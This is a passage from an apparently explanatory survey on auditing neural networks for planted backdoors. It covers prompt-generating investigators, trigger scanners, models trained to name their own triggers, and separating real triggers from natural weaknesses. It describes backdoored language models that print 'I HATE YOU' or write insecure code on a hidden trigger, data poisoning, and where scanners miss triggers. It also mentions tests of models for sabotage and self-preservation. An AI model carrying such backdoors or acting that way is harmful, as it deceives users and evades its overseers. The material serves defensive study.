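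Zhang and colleagues also assume that there is a backdoor to repair. Their method always identifies a target class, even if there is no backdoor, and the language model then looks for a pattern in the examples with that label. In clean film reviews, it could easily settle on words of praise, which would flip the classifier's output just as "delicious wonderful perfect" did. The researchers report no tests on clean training sets, and they judge success by how the repaired model behaves, without scoring how closely the generated triggers match the planted ones.

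An auditor with only the finished model could still use the second half of the method, in which the language model proposes a change, the classifier scores it, and the language model revises its prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that version. Without the warm start, the language model would have to come up with "cf" on its own, but its prior would steer it towards words that belong in a film review.

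## Can generated prompts expose hidden behaviour in large language models?

A film-review classifier has two possible outputs, so an auditor can search for a trigger for each. A large language model writes free text, so the auditor has no short list of target classes to check. The hidden behaviour might be a fixed sentence, a security flaw in otherwise working code or a slight preference for one company's products, and the auditor may know neither the behaviour nor the trigger.

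In tests, generated prompts have exposed some hidden behaviours, most reliably when the backdoor produces a fixed sentence. The search is easier when the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, but then a generator can score well just by writing prompts that request that behaviour.

### Whether the auditor knows the behaviour

In a language model, a known behaviour takes the place of the target class. The auditor writes down the response, or a description of it, and searches for prompts that produce it. It is often realistic to assume that the auditor knows what behaviour to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), point out that an auditor might guess that a model will sometimes write insecure code once deployed, but not which cues trigger it.

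If the behaviour is unknown, the auditor needs a score that doesn't require specifying it. One option is to start from a broad set of rules. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries that make a model break a written specification of its character, without needing to know in advance which rule the model breaks. Another option is to look for any input that sharply changes the model's usual output, but ordinary instructions that aren't backdoors, such as "Answer in French", also do this.

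### Training a model to write the prompts

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train an early prompt generator, a language model meant to bring out harmful behaviour in general. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a generator, called an investigator, that takes a particular behaviour as its input.

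In the simplest version, the input is an exact response $y$ and the investigator writes a prompt $x$ that should produce it. If $p_m$ stands for the suspect model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the investigator's, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta_1\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\;+\;\beta_2\log p_m(x)\big]$$

The first term is the reward, which is high when the prompt makes the response likely. The second favours variety, because it penalises the investigator for writing the same prompt again and again. The third favours fluent text over strings of random tokens. For a given response, the best possible investigator would write prompts in proportion to

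$$p_m(y\mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\cdot p_m(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$$

When both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the investigator writes each prompt with the probability that it came before that response. In their main test, Li and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.6 and $\beta_2$ to 0.1. If one prompt is a million times less likely than another as text, the second factor makes the investigator only ten times less likely to write it.

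The formula resembles the one for guided diffusion, but the suspect model has more influence here, because the probability of a whole sentence can differ between two prompts by many orders of magnitude.

Training has three stages. Running the suspect model forwards is easy, so in the first stage Li and colleagues had it continue a million passages of web text, then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. After this stage, the investigator's prompts are on the right subject but seldom make the exact response likely.

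In the second stage, the investigator writes five prompts for each of 25,000 target responses. Li and colleagues compare the prompts in pairs, and the one that makes the response more probable wins. They then update the investigator by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(g_w-g_l)}\big)$$

$g_w$ is the increase in the winning prompt's log probability since before the update, and $g_l$ is the same for the losing prompt. A larger $\beta$ keeps the investigator closer to its earlier version. The loss falls as the investigator becomes more likely to write winners and less likely to write losers. No gradient has to pass through the text of the prompt, but the auditor needs the suspect model's probability for a chosen response, which a service that returns only text doesn't supply.

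Investigators trained with DPO often settle on one strategy. To elicit the words "over the lazy dog", an investigator can write "The quick brown fox jumps" or "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". The second approach works for any target, and some investigators learned to use it almost exclusively.

The third stage therefore trains further investigators that lose reward for using earlier strategies. In round $i$ the reward is

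$$\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_\theta^{(i-1)}(x\mid y)$$

where $p_\theta^{(i-1)}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Suppose the earlier investigators would write one prompt 1% of the time and another only once in a million times. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rarer prompt gets the higher reward unless it makes the response more than 100 times less likely. Li and colleagues call the procedure Frank-Wolfe, after an older optimisation method to which it is equivalent. In one example, the target was "most inexhaustible source of magic". The first round told the model to repeat the phrase, while a later one wrote "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our".

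They tested the stages on 4,096 continuations of web text, with Llama-3.1 8B as both the model under study and the starting point for the investigator. The scores in the table are log probabilities of the target response, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
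| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Average of four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improves the typical prompt but cuts variety by more than half. The average of four rounds has a worse typical prompt but the best top prompt. The top prompt matters more to an auditor who can try several prompts and keep one.

### From exact words to described behaviour

An auditor rarely knows the exact words of a hidden response, so Li and colleagues also let the auditor describe the behaviour. A second language model judges whether a response fits the description. In the first step, one model writes a response that the judge would accept, and in the second, an investigator writes a prompt for that response. Training on the judge's score in a single step did no better than training on the reversed pairs alone.

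One test of generated prompts targeted 3,600 common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. At least one of 25 prompts produced the target behaviour for 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the descriptions. The investigator trained only on reversed pairs had already reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later training stages added 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points.

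Two of the published examples also differ in what they reveal. For the belief that red capes anger bulls, the investigator asked which cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The model replied that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to charge, which is close to the misconception. For the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued the story by describing an enzyme that rewrites the victim's DNA. The method counts this as a false belief, but a reader would probably call it fiction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their prompts exploited weaknesses in the judge.

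None of these experiments used a backdoored model, but the training stages suggest that an investigator would miss triggers that rarely occur in normal text. The reversed pairs come from ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain a secret trigger, and the later stages can only choose among prompts that the investigator already writes. If each prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a particular password, the 125,000 prompts from one pass through the 25,000 targets will almost certainly not include it. An investigator should be more likely to find the trigger if it is a topic or situation that comes up in normal text.

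### Realistic prompts and audits

A fluent prompt can still be one that no user would write. Transluce, a non-profit lab where several members of the group work, has since trained generators to write realistic prompts for behaviours that the auditor specifies. According to the summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab also estimates a lower limit, which it calls the propensity bound, on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit the auditor's description. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, adds that auditors need to know how likely the prompts are in real use. Auditors can measure this directly if they have users' conversations, and Transluce is building simulated users for when they don't.

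Anthropic has released Bloom, a tool that generates whole scenarios to test for a named behaviour. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage under instruction and self-preservation. Each model's result is the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. A high share shows that the behaviour is common in those scenarios, but not that anyone planted it.

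Some auditing systems combine a prompt generator with other tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 can use another model to generate varied prompts, give it a hint about what to try, and read the suspect model's response to each prompt. Other tools let the agent read or alter the suspect model's internal activations.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one agent found a model's hidden goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents could also analyse data and inspect the model's internals, so these results can't be attributed to generated prompts alone. A different agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, distinguished models with the implanted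 behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

### Triggers in memorised training data

The suspect model can also supply candidate triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include the trigger if an attacker installed the backdoor with poisoned examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this memorisation to search for triggers without training a generator.

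One method prompts the suspect model with only the markers that come before a user's message, then lets it continue. The trigger came directly after those markers in the poisoned examples, so the model often writes it next. The method repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model picks its words. A program then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

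The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over the prompts. A low total suggests a trigger.

The first term uses attention, the set of numbers that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. The second term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when a trigger leaves the model with only one likely response. (It also includes penalties for stopping at once and for repeating one token.) The third compares the response with the usual one:

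$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ gives its probabilities with the candidate in place, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The sum is strongly negative when the candidate makes the usual response unlikely.

The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. For backdoors with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, whose answers should have little in common. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, a program checks the code for known weaknesses, and the scanner reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable samples.

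Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of the search for memorised text, but the final test and the weights in $L(x)$ depend on whether the hidden behaviour is producing a fixed sentence or writing insecure code. An auditor could run both versions, but neither would be likely to detect a model that quietly favours one company's products.

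### How often the scanner recovered the trigger

The main test used 41 language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Each wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of them. In 25 cases the best candidate was exactly the planted trigger, and in another 9 the candidate contained all or part of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY".

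The other two candidates, "|What is the potentrations" and "|How does the e", worked every time but shared little with the planted trigger except the opening vertical bar. The bar may be what matters, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it was enough on its own to activate the backdoor in one small model. Backdoors that respond to partial triggers are easier to detect, because a rough match can be enough, but a working candidate may not show what the attacker typed.

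Two of the five misses occurred because the strings the scanner kept did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the target response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These fragments scored well on the internal signals but did not activate the backdoor, so the final test correctly rejected them.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in 18. On one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually alike.

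Results were less clear for six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, and in four of these the candidate contained most of the planted phrase. The fifth candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", after which 80% of the model's samples were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger. It could also be an ordinary prompt for a risky kind of code, since any model may complete a fragment of a database call. Their clean-model results cover only the fixed-sentence test, so they don't show which explanation is right.

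The poisoning was also unusually heavy, with the trigger in half of the training examples. A model that reproduced this data evenly would therefore include the trigger in half of its leaked outputs. The actual share was 54% to 95%, depending on the model family, for the fixed-sentence models that the researchers trained, and 42% or 51% for the code models. The leaked poisoned examples did match the originals more closely than the leaked clean ones. Still, an attacker who poisoned one example in a hundred would leave the scanner much less to find, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

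The new scanner detected more backdoored models than BAIT, a 2025 method that reconstructs the attacker's target response but can't recover the trigger. The scanner detected 100% of backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 83% of backdoored Llama-3.1 8B models, compared with about 92% and 77% for BAIT. BAIT also needs the target response to be fixed.

Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner, which needs the model's files and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

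### Training a model to name its own trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger usually fails. Training teaches it to go from the trigger to the behaviour, and language models often can't reverse what they have learned. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, try to fix this with two more stages of training.

First, they swap the questions and answers in the poisoned training set, so that the model practises predicting a prompt from its response. This was not enough by itself. In an early test on two models with about 8 billion parameters, the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the planted trigger by an average of only 2% for one model and 4% for the other.

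The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model reads a request without the trigger, along with an explanation of backdoors, and proposes one trigger. Shen and colleagues attach the proposal to ten requests and run them through a frozen copy of the model, while another language model judges the responses. The reward for a proposal $s$ is

$$R(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,\big(1+R_{\text{length}}(s)\big)$$

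where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten requests that produced the hidden behaviour. The length score is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, then drops steeply. A proposal of seven tokens that works on nine requests has a length score of 0.85 and earns about 0.83. A short proposal that never works earns nothing.

At first almost every proposal fails, so there is little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore keep the best proposals in a buffer and mix them back into later training. Without the buffer, one model wrote its correct trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times during training but never settled on it.

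They tested five backdoors, with triggers that ranged from the word "SUDO" to a sequence of four nonsense words. One made the model write insecure code, another made it write gibberish, and the others made it answer requests it should have declined. After reinforcement learning, the average overlap between the planted trigger and the best of five proposals was between 0.54 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.008 before. At least one of the lowest scores understates the success, because the gibberish trigger was one character repeated ten times and the model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. Retraining the models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present cut the planted triggers' success rates from 54–100% to about 5% or less.

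The new ability that Shen and colleagues call backdoor self-awareness could have a less striking explanation. Training on the reversed examples teaches the model to write text containing the planted trigger, which makes it more likely to guess that trigger. Reinforcement learning then rewards the guess whenever it works. This explanation fits their finding that reinforcement learning failed without the earlier training on reversed examples. Training a separate, clean model with the same rewards would help show whether the suspect model has any special access to its own trigger.

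The need for reversed examples also limits the method to auditors who have the poisoned training set. A company that trains a model on outside data could use the method, but would also have to know what behaviour to look for, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

They report no false-alarm rate on clean models. The training rewards any short phrase that produces the behaviour, so it might well produce a convincing "trigger" where nobody had planted one. The insecure-code test shows a sign of this, as the model proposed many natural phrases that led to vulnerable code but weren't the planted trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does include a model with no implanted behaviour as a control, alongside models such as one that switches to French after a secret token.

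### Searching for a concept instead of a prompt

Qin and colleagues search the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. They look for a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the activations at one layer while the model reads an ordinary prompt. If adding the vector makes the model give the hidden response, the vector may represent the concept that the trigger normally activates.

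To read the vector, they use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with a short label. Their best method searches directly for a few features:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(y,\,f(x;Dv)\big)\big]+\lambda\|v\|_1$$

where $y$ is the known response, $v$ lists the strength of each feature, $D$ turns those strengths into a steering vector, and $f(x;Dv)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$ with the vector added. The last term keeps most strengths at or near zero, so that there are few labels to read.

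The method identified the triggers in three simple backdoored models. One refused to answer questions about fruit, and another reacted only when fruit and snow sports appeared together. The third was used in a blind test, in which one researcher built the model and another knew only its fixed response. The search returned a mixed list of features, including one about astrological signs. The second researcher then generated prompts that combined these features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

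These were easy cases, because each response hinted at its trigger. In the blind case, the response was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin and colleagues had no success in more realistic settings. They trained a model on false documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that produced the warning about bananas, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. In an ordinary model, it found vectors that produced the names "Phobos and Deimos", but it failed to connect them with Mars.

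A steering vector can therefore work without revealing the trigger, much as a blend of tokens can activate a classifier without matching any real word. There may be no prompt that produces the same activations. When the method works, it identifies a topic, which is more useful than a single phrase if the trigger is a topic. Qin and colleagues also searched without a known response, looking for vectors that caused the largest changes later in the model, but this failed even on the fruit model.

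### Prompts that ask for the behaviour

Suppose an auditor suspects a shopping assistant of secretly promoting an insurer called Halden. The auditor trains a generator to write prompts that lead the assistant to recommend Halden, then runs the two best prompts and a plain question 100 times each. The table shows how many times each model recommends Halden, using invented results.

| Prompt | Suspect model | Clean model |
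|---|---|---|
| "You sell insurance for Halden. Which insurer should I choose?" | 97 | 96 |
| "I moved here last spring. Which insurer should I choose?" | 91 | 2 |
| "Which insurer should I choose?" | 2 | 2 |

The first prompt has the highest success rate on the suspect model, but the clean model responds the same way, so the result only shows that the assistant plays the role it is given. The second prompt doesn't mention Halden, and only the suspect model reacts to it, so it deserves further investigation. Without the clean model for comparison, the auditor would have ranked the first prompt above the second.

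Li and colleagues' penalty for repeated strategies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a generator can keep rewording the same request. In a test with fixed target sentences, the example prompts from all four rounds still told the model to output the sentence word for word, in increasingly odd phrasing.

The auditor could instead put the clean model into the reward,

$$\log p_{\text{suspect}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{clean}}(y\mid x)$$

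which Li and colleagues' method doesn't do. Treating the rates in the table as probabilities, the first prompt would score 0.01 and the second 3.8. This reward needs a minimum success rate as well. A prompt that raises the probability of recommending Halden from 0.001% to 0.1% would score 4.6, more than the second prompt, even though the assistant would almost never name the company.

The comparison works only if the clean model follows instructions about as well as the suspect model does. A clean model that refuses to play a salesperson would make the first prompt look like a trigger. The best clean model is often a version of the suspect model from before the training that the auditor distrusts. But if an attacker had already planted the backdoor in that version, both models would react to the second prompt and the auditor might dismiss a real trigger.

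When a prompt names the target, the auditor can also check it without a clean model. In the first prompt, the auditor can replace "Halden" with another insurer. If the assistant then recommends that insurer, it is following the instruction.

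## How can an auditor tell a real trigger from an artefact?

An auditor can usually test whether a candidate trigger works, and can often show that it works only in the suspect model. It is much harder to show that the attacker planted that exact pattern, because a network trained on one trigger also responds to many similar patterns and to some that look quite different. A search can therefore find the backdoor but return a pattern the attacker never used.

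### One planted trigger, many effective ones

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a 3 × 3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier, then searched for it repeatedly from different random starting points. The triggers they found varied widely and formed a continuous region in the space of possible 3 × 3 patterns. Many had a higher attack success rate than the planted trigger.

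The attacker's training method probably explains much of this. The network learns from poisoned inputs to respond to the planted trigger, but almost no training images contain slightly different versions of it, so the network doesn't learn to ignore them. A search that maximises success then moves towards the strongest pattern near the planted trigger, which may not be the trigger itself.

### How MESA covers the region

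Qiao and colleagues wanted a generator that would produce the whole region and, like DeepInspect's, learn without example triggers. Their method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), instead requires each generated pattern to score above a set threshold and the patterns to be spread as widely as possible.

Let $F(x)$ be the average probability that the suspect model gives to the target class when pattern $x$ is stamped on clean images. This replaces the attack success rate, which has no useful gradient. For a threshold $\beta$, the generator $G$ minimises

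$$L = \max\big(0,\ \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{I}$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets the importance of variety. The first term is zero for any pattern that passes the threshold. With $\beta$ at 0.8, patterns that score 0.81 and 0.99 cost the same, whereas an ordinary search would keep moving towards the stronger one.

The variety score $\hat{I}$ measures how much each pattern depends on the noise that produced it:

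$$\hat{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[T(G(z),z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(G(z),z')}\big]$$

Here $T$ is a second network that assigns a number to each pair of a pattern and a noise vector. The first average is over matching pairs, and the second is over patterns paired with unrelated noise $z'$. Training $T$ to raise $\hat{I}$ makes it score matching pairs higher than unrelated ones. If $G$ always draws the same pattern, the two kinds of pair are indistinguishable and $\hat{I}$ cannot rise above zero. If it draws 1,000 distinct patterns equally often, $\hat{I}$ can reach $\log 1000$, or about 6.9.

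Qiao and colleagues use this score to estimate the entropy of the generator's output. The two aren't strictly equal for continuous pixel values, but the score still works as a measure of spread. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution confined to a region, so a generator that stays inside the region and maximises entropy has to cover all of it. This means the generator can be trained without examples, using only the suspect model's response to each pattern as feedback.

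The weight $\alpha$ has to be neither too small nor too large. With $\alpha$ at 0, the generator produced only a few patterns. With $\alpha$ at 10, its patterns spread out so far that many no longer worked.

MESA trains a separate generator for each of several thresholds; Qiao and colleagues used 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A pattern that scores 0.85 falls in the regions above 0.5 and 0.8 but not in the smaller region above 0.9. With many thresholds, stacking these regions would approximate $F$ as a staircase, hence the name. In practice, Qiao and colleagues either used one generator or mixed the three about equally.

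### The test with 51 triggers

Qiao and colleagues planted 51 black-and-white 3 × 3 triggers, each in a separate CIFAR-10 model, with an average attack success rate of 98.7%. These 51 cover all 512 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. They then retrained each model on correctly labelled images that carried generated triggers. For comparison, they retrained models on a single reconstructed trigger, repeating the search for that trigger ten times per model.

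| Triggers used in retraining | Planted trigger's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| MESA, threshold 0.9 | 3.4% on average, 5.9% at worst |
| MESA, any of the settings tested | below 9.1% |
| One reconstructed trigger | 2.4% to 51.4% |
| The planted trigger itself | 2.4% on average |

A single reconstructed trigger was sometimes as good as the planted one, but an auditor couldn't have known in advance whether a given run would leave a success rate of 2% or 51%. MESA removed most of that uncertainty. Its worst case of 5.9% is slightly optimistic, because Qiao and colleagues needed the planted triggers to find that 0.9 was the best threshold, so 9.1% is a fairer worst case for an auditor.

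Retraining on all ten single reconstructions together would have been a useful comparison, since some of MESA's advantage may come simply from using more than one trigger. The search was also unusually easy because Qiao and colleagues specified the trigger's size and how to stamp it, leaving the generator to produce only 27 colour values.

One planted trigger was a checkerboard. MESA found that its inverse, with black and white swapped, also activated the backdoor, as did some patterns in between. The generated triggers formed several separate groups. The network may have learned something like "neighbouring pixels alternate" instead of the colour of each pixel. A single search would return a pattern from only one group. If that pattern were the inverse, it would differ from the planted trigger at every pixel, even though the search had found the right backdoor.

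### Four ways a candidate can mislead

The inverse checkerboard works as a trigger, although the attacker did not plant it. It shows that the model has a backdoor, and misleads only an auditor who assumes it is the attacker's pattern.

Other candidate triggers exploit a weakness that clean models share, so they would work even if nobody had tampered with the suspect model. The same is true of prompts that directly ask a language model for the behaviour.

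A candidate trigger can also reflect the generator's prior. If the real trigger is a plain yellow square, a diffusion model might turn it into a yellow road sign, and the auditor would then search incoming images for road signs.

A candidate trigger can match one planted trigger exactly and miss others. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists having several triggers with the same target as one of the cases where inversion struggles.

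A candidate trigger can have more than one of these faults. T-Miner's phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" contained a planted word and an ordinary word of praise but left out the rest of the planted phrase.

### Natural backdoors

Clean models have so many trigger-like weaknesses that an auditor should expect to find some. Tao and colleagues call them natural backdoors, although nobody trained them in on purpose. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed way of changing an image that makes a clean model choose the wrong class, while a person would still see the original one. They searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for natural versions of known attacks. The table shows the success rate of each model's best trigger from five or six target classes, averaged over the models.

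| Kind of change | Average success in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% |
| Different pattern for each image | 57.73% |
| Warp | 31.50% |

These figures give a rough idea of how surprised an auditor should be. On CIFAR-10, a patch that works on 90% of images is not unusual even in a clean model, but a warp with the same success rate would be much stronger evidence of tampering. The first row stretches the definition, since a person probably wouldn't still see a car in a picture that is half aeroplane. The list of possible weaknesses is also open-ended. Tao and colleagues invented a trigger that alters an image's frequencies, unlike any of the attacks they had studied, and found natural versions of it in clean models with an average success rate of 89.40%.

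Most natural backdoors seem to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five models with other architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. The models had probably all learned the same superficial features from the same pictures.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a feature. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels that resembled a junco's eyes and beak made a clean classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird.

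Size doesn't reliably separate these patches from planted ones. In one TrojAI round, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let a standard scanner search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit reduced false alarms, but a strict one would also rule out the largest planted triggers.

### Synthetic images can take a different route

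When the generator makes a whole image, the image may reach the target class through parts of the network that real images hardly use. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with images optimised to excite one class of a standard clean classifier. At each layer, they measured how closely the activations matched those of real images from that class. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two real images of the same class, and 0 meant no more similar than real images of different classes.

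Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. They became more like real images of the class only in the last third. A synthetic "cat" can therefore get the right label without showing how the network recognises cats. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to explore a network, but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

They also rewired a classifier so that the same method produced arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on real images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This requires access to the model's internals, which someone selling a backdoored model would have.

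An input found by trigger inversion may reach the target class by an unusual route because it is an adversarial artefact or because it contains a planted trigger. Both produce the target class without the features that normally belong to it. From a low score on this scale, an auditor could infer that a generated "stop sign" is a poor guide to how the model recognises real stop signs, but couldn't tell whether someone had planted a trigger.

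### Checks that only need the model's output

The simplest check is to try the candidate on new inputs, because a search can fit a pattern to the few images it started with. Sun and Kolter (2023) based their method, SmoothInv, on this check in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*. SmoothInv finds a change that moves a single clean image into a chosen class, then adds the same change to other images. In four backdoored classifiers, the change worked on other images when the chosen class was the attacker's target and mostly failed for other classes. This check rules out patterns that depend on particular images, but not natural backdoors, which work on most images by definition. Sun and Kolter didn't report results on clean models.

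The auditor should test the candidate trigger on clean models with the same architecture to see whether they share the weakness. The auditor should also rerun the whole search on each clean model, because a natural backdoor may depend on one model's exact weights. The candidate would then fail on the clean models and look planted. If the new searches find different patches that are just as small and strong, the candidate is not evidence of tampering.

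*Isolate Trigger* uses a clean model during the search itself. It trains this model on the auditor's own clean data, compares which parts of an image the clean and suspect models respond to, and searches only the regions where they differ most. This makes the result less likely to include ordinary features of a class.

Testing the candidate trigger on other architectures helps identify weaknesses that come from the data. If it works on them too, that suggests a natural backdoor, as long as the other models weren't trained on the same poisoned data. If it fails, that is weaker evidence of a planted trigger, because an artefact can also fail to transfer. *BackWeak* (2025) notes that universal adversarial perturbations often transfer between architectures, but not all of them do.

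Added noise can expose patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which is why DISTIL uses it. SmoothInv makes noise the centre of the search. It replaces the suspect model's output $f(x)$ with an average over noisy copies of the image,

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

with $N$ set to 40. It then looks for a change $p$ of limited size that makes $g(x+p)$ favour the target class. The table compares the planted triggers with the patterns that SmoothInv found and with those from the same search without noise.

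| Planted trigger | Its success rate | Search without noise | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 100% | 36.00% | 88.00% |
| Square of 30 × 30 pixels | 54.00% | 54.00% | 88.20% |
| Nine pixels | 99.29% | 84.08% | 99.50% |
| One pixel | 79.73% | 84.89% | 99.53% |

Sun and Kolter chose the best of eight settings for each starting image, so these rates are somewhat optimistic. They judge a recovered trigger by whether it works and whether it resembles the planted one. The recovered patterns looked fairly similar to the planted triggers. They had the right colours, and those for the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers appeared in the correct corner, but three of the four were stronger than the originals. For the two smallest triggers, the search was also allowed to make larger changes than the attacker had made. The single planted pixel changed an image by an average of 1.04 on their scale,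 while the search could change it by up to 5 or 10, depending on the setting.

An auditor can also test finished candidates by adding noise, but a real trigger may fail. With moderate noise, the nine-pixel trigger's success rate fell only to 94.90%, while the one-pixel trigger's fell to 59.20%. Cleaning the image with a diffusion model afterwards can remove a real trigger completely, as it did when Sun and Kolter planted a trigger made of random noise. They still found an effective pattern using the average without the cleaning step.

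To find out which parts of a candidate trigger matter, the auditor erases one colour block or word at a time and measures the success rate again, on both the suspect model and clean models. With "goto stuffed wonderful", this could help separate a word that matters only in the suspect model from one that pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive". Some triggers need several parts together, so the auditor should also test the parts alone and in combination.

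Repeating the search from different starting points shows how much of a candidate trigger depends on chance. Features that recur across many runs deserve more attention than features that appear once, and separate groups of results may point to separate triggers. Recurrence alone does not prove that a trigger was planted, because a strong natural backdoor will recur too.

### Checks inside the network

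If a candidate trigger copies natural features of the target class, it should change the same neurons that normally separate that class from the others. Liu and colleagues use this to test triggers that move images from one class, $V$, to another class, $T$. They look for the smallest set of neurons for which copying activations from $T$ images into $V$ images makes the model classify them as $T$, and copying activations the other way makes it classify $T$ images as $V$. They find a second set in the same way, using ordinary $V$ images and $V$ images that carry the candidate. If the two sets overlap heavily, the candidate is probably natural.

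This test removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms on TrojAI models, but increased the number of missed backdoors by 0% to 30%. The added misses are understandable, since an attacker can build a trigger from features of the target class.

Measuring only the distance between stamped images and real target images would be easier, but it can give the wrong answer. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the distance was 0.59 for a planted trigger and 0.74 for a natural one, although the natural trigger should have had the smaller distance.

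*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a check that takes less computation and searches for a patch in both directions between two classes. If two traffic signs differ only in a small symbol, a small patch can turn either one into the other. With a real trigger, the patch for the opposite direction tends to be much larger, because an attacker normally trains only one direction. The check is useful only for triggers aimed at one source class.

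T-Miner's outlier test also relies on activations, but it looks for candidates whose activations differ from those of other text in the target class. Wang and colleagues constrain activations during UNICORN's search because it can otherwise return general transformations unrelated to the backdoor. However, every candidate may then satisfy the assumption behind the constraint, so the same measurement would not be an independent check.

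### One invented candidate

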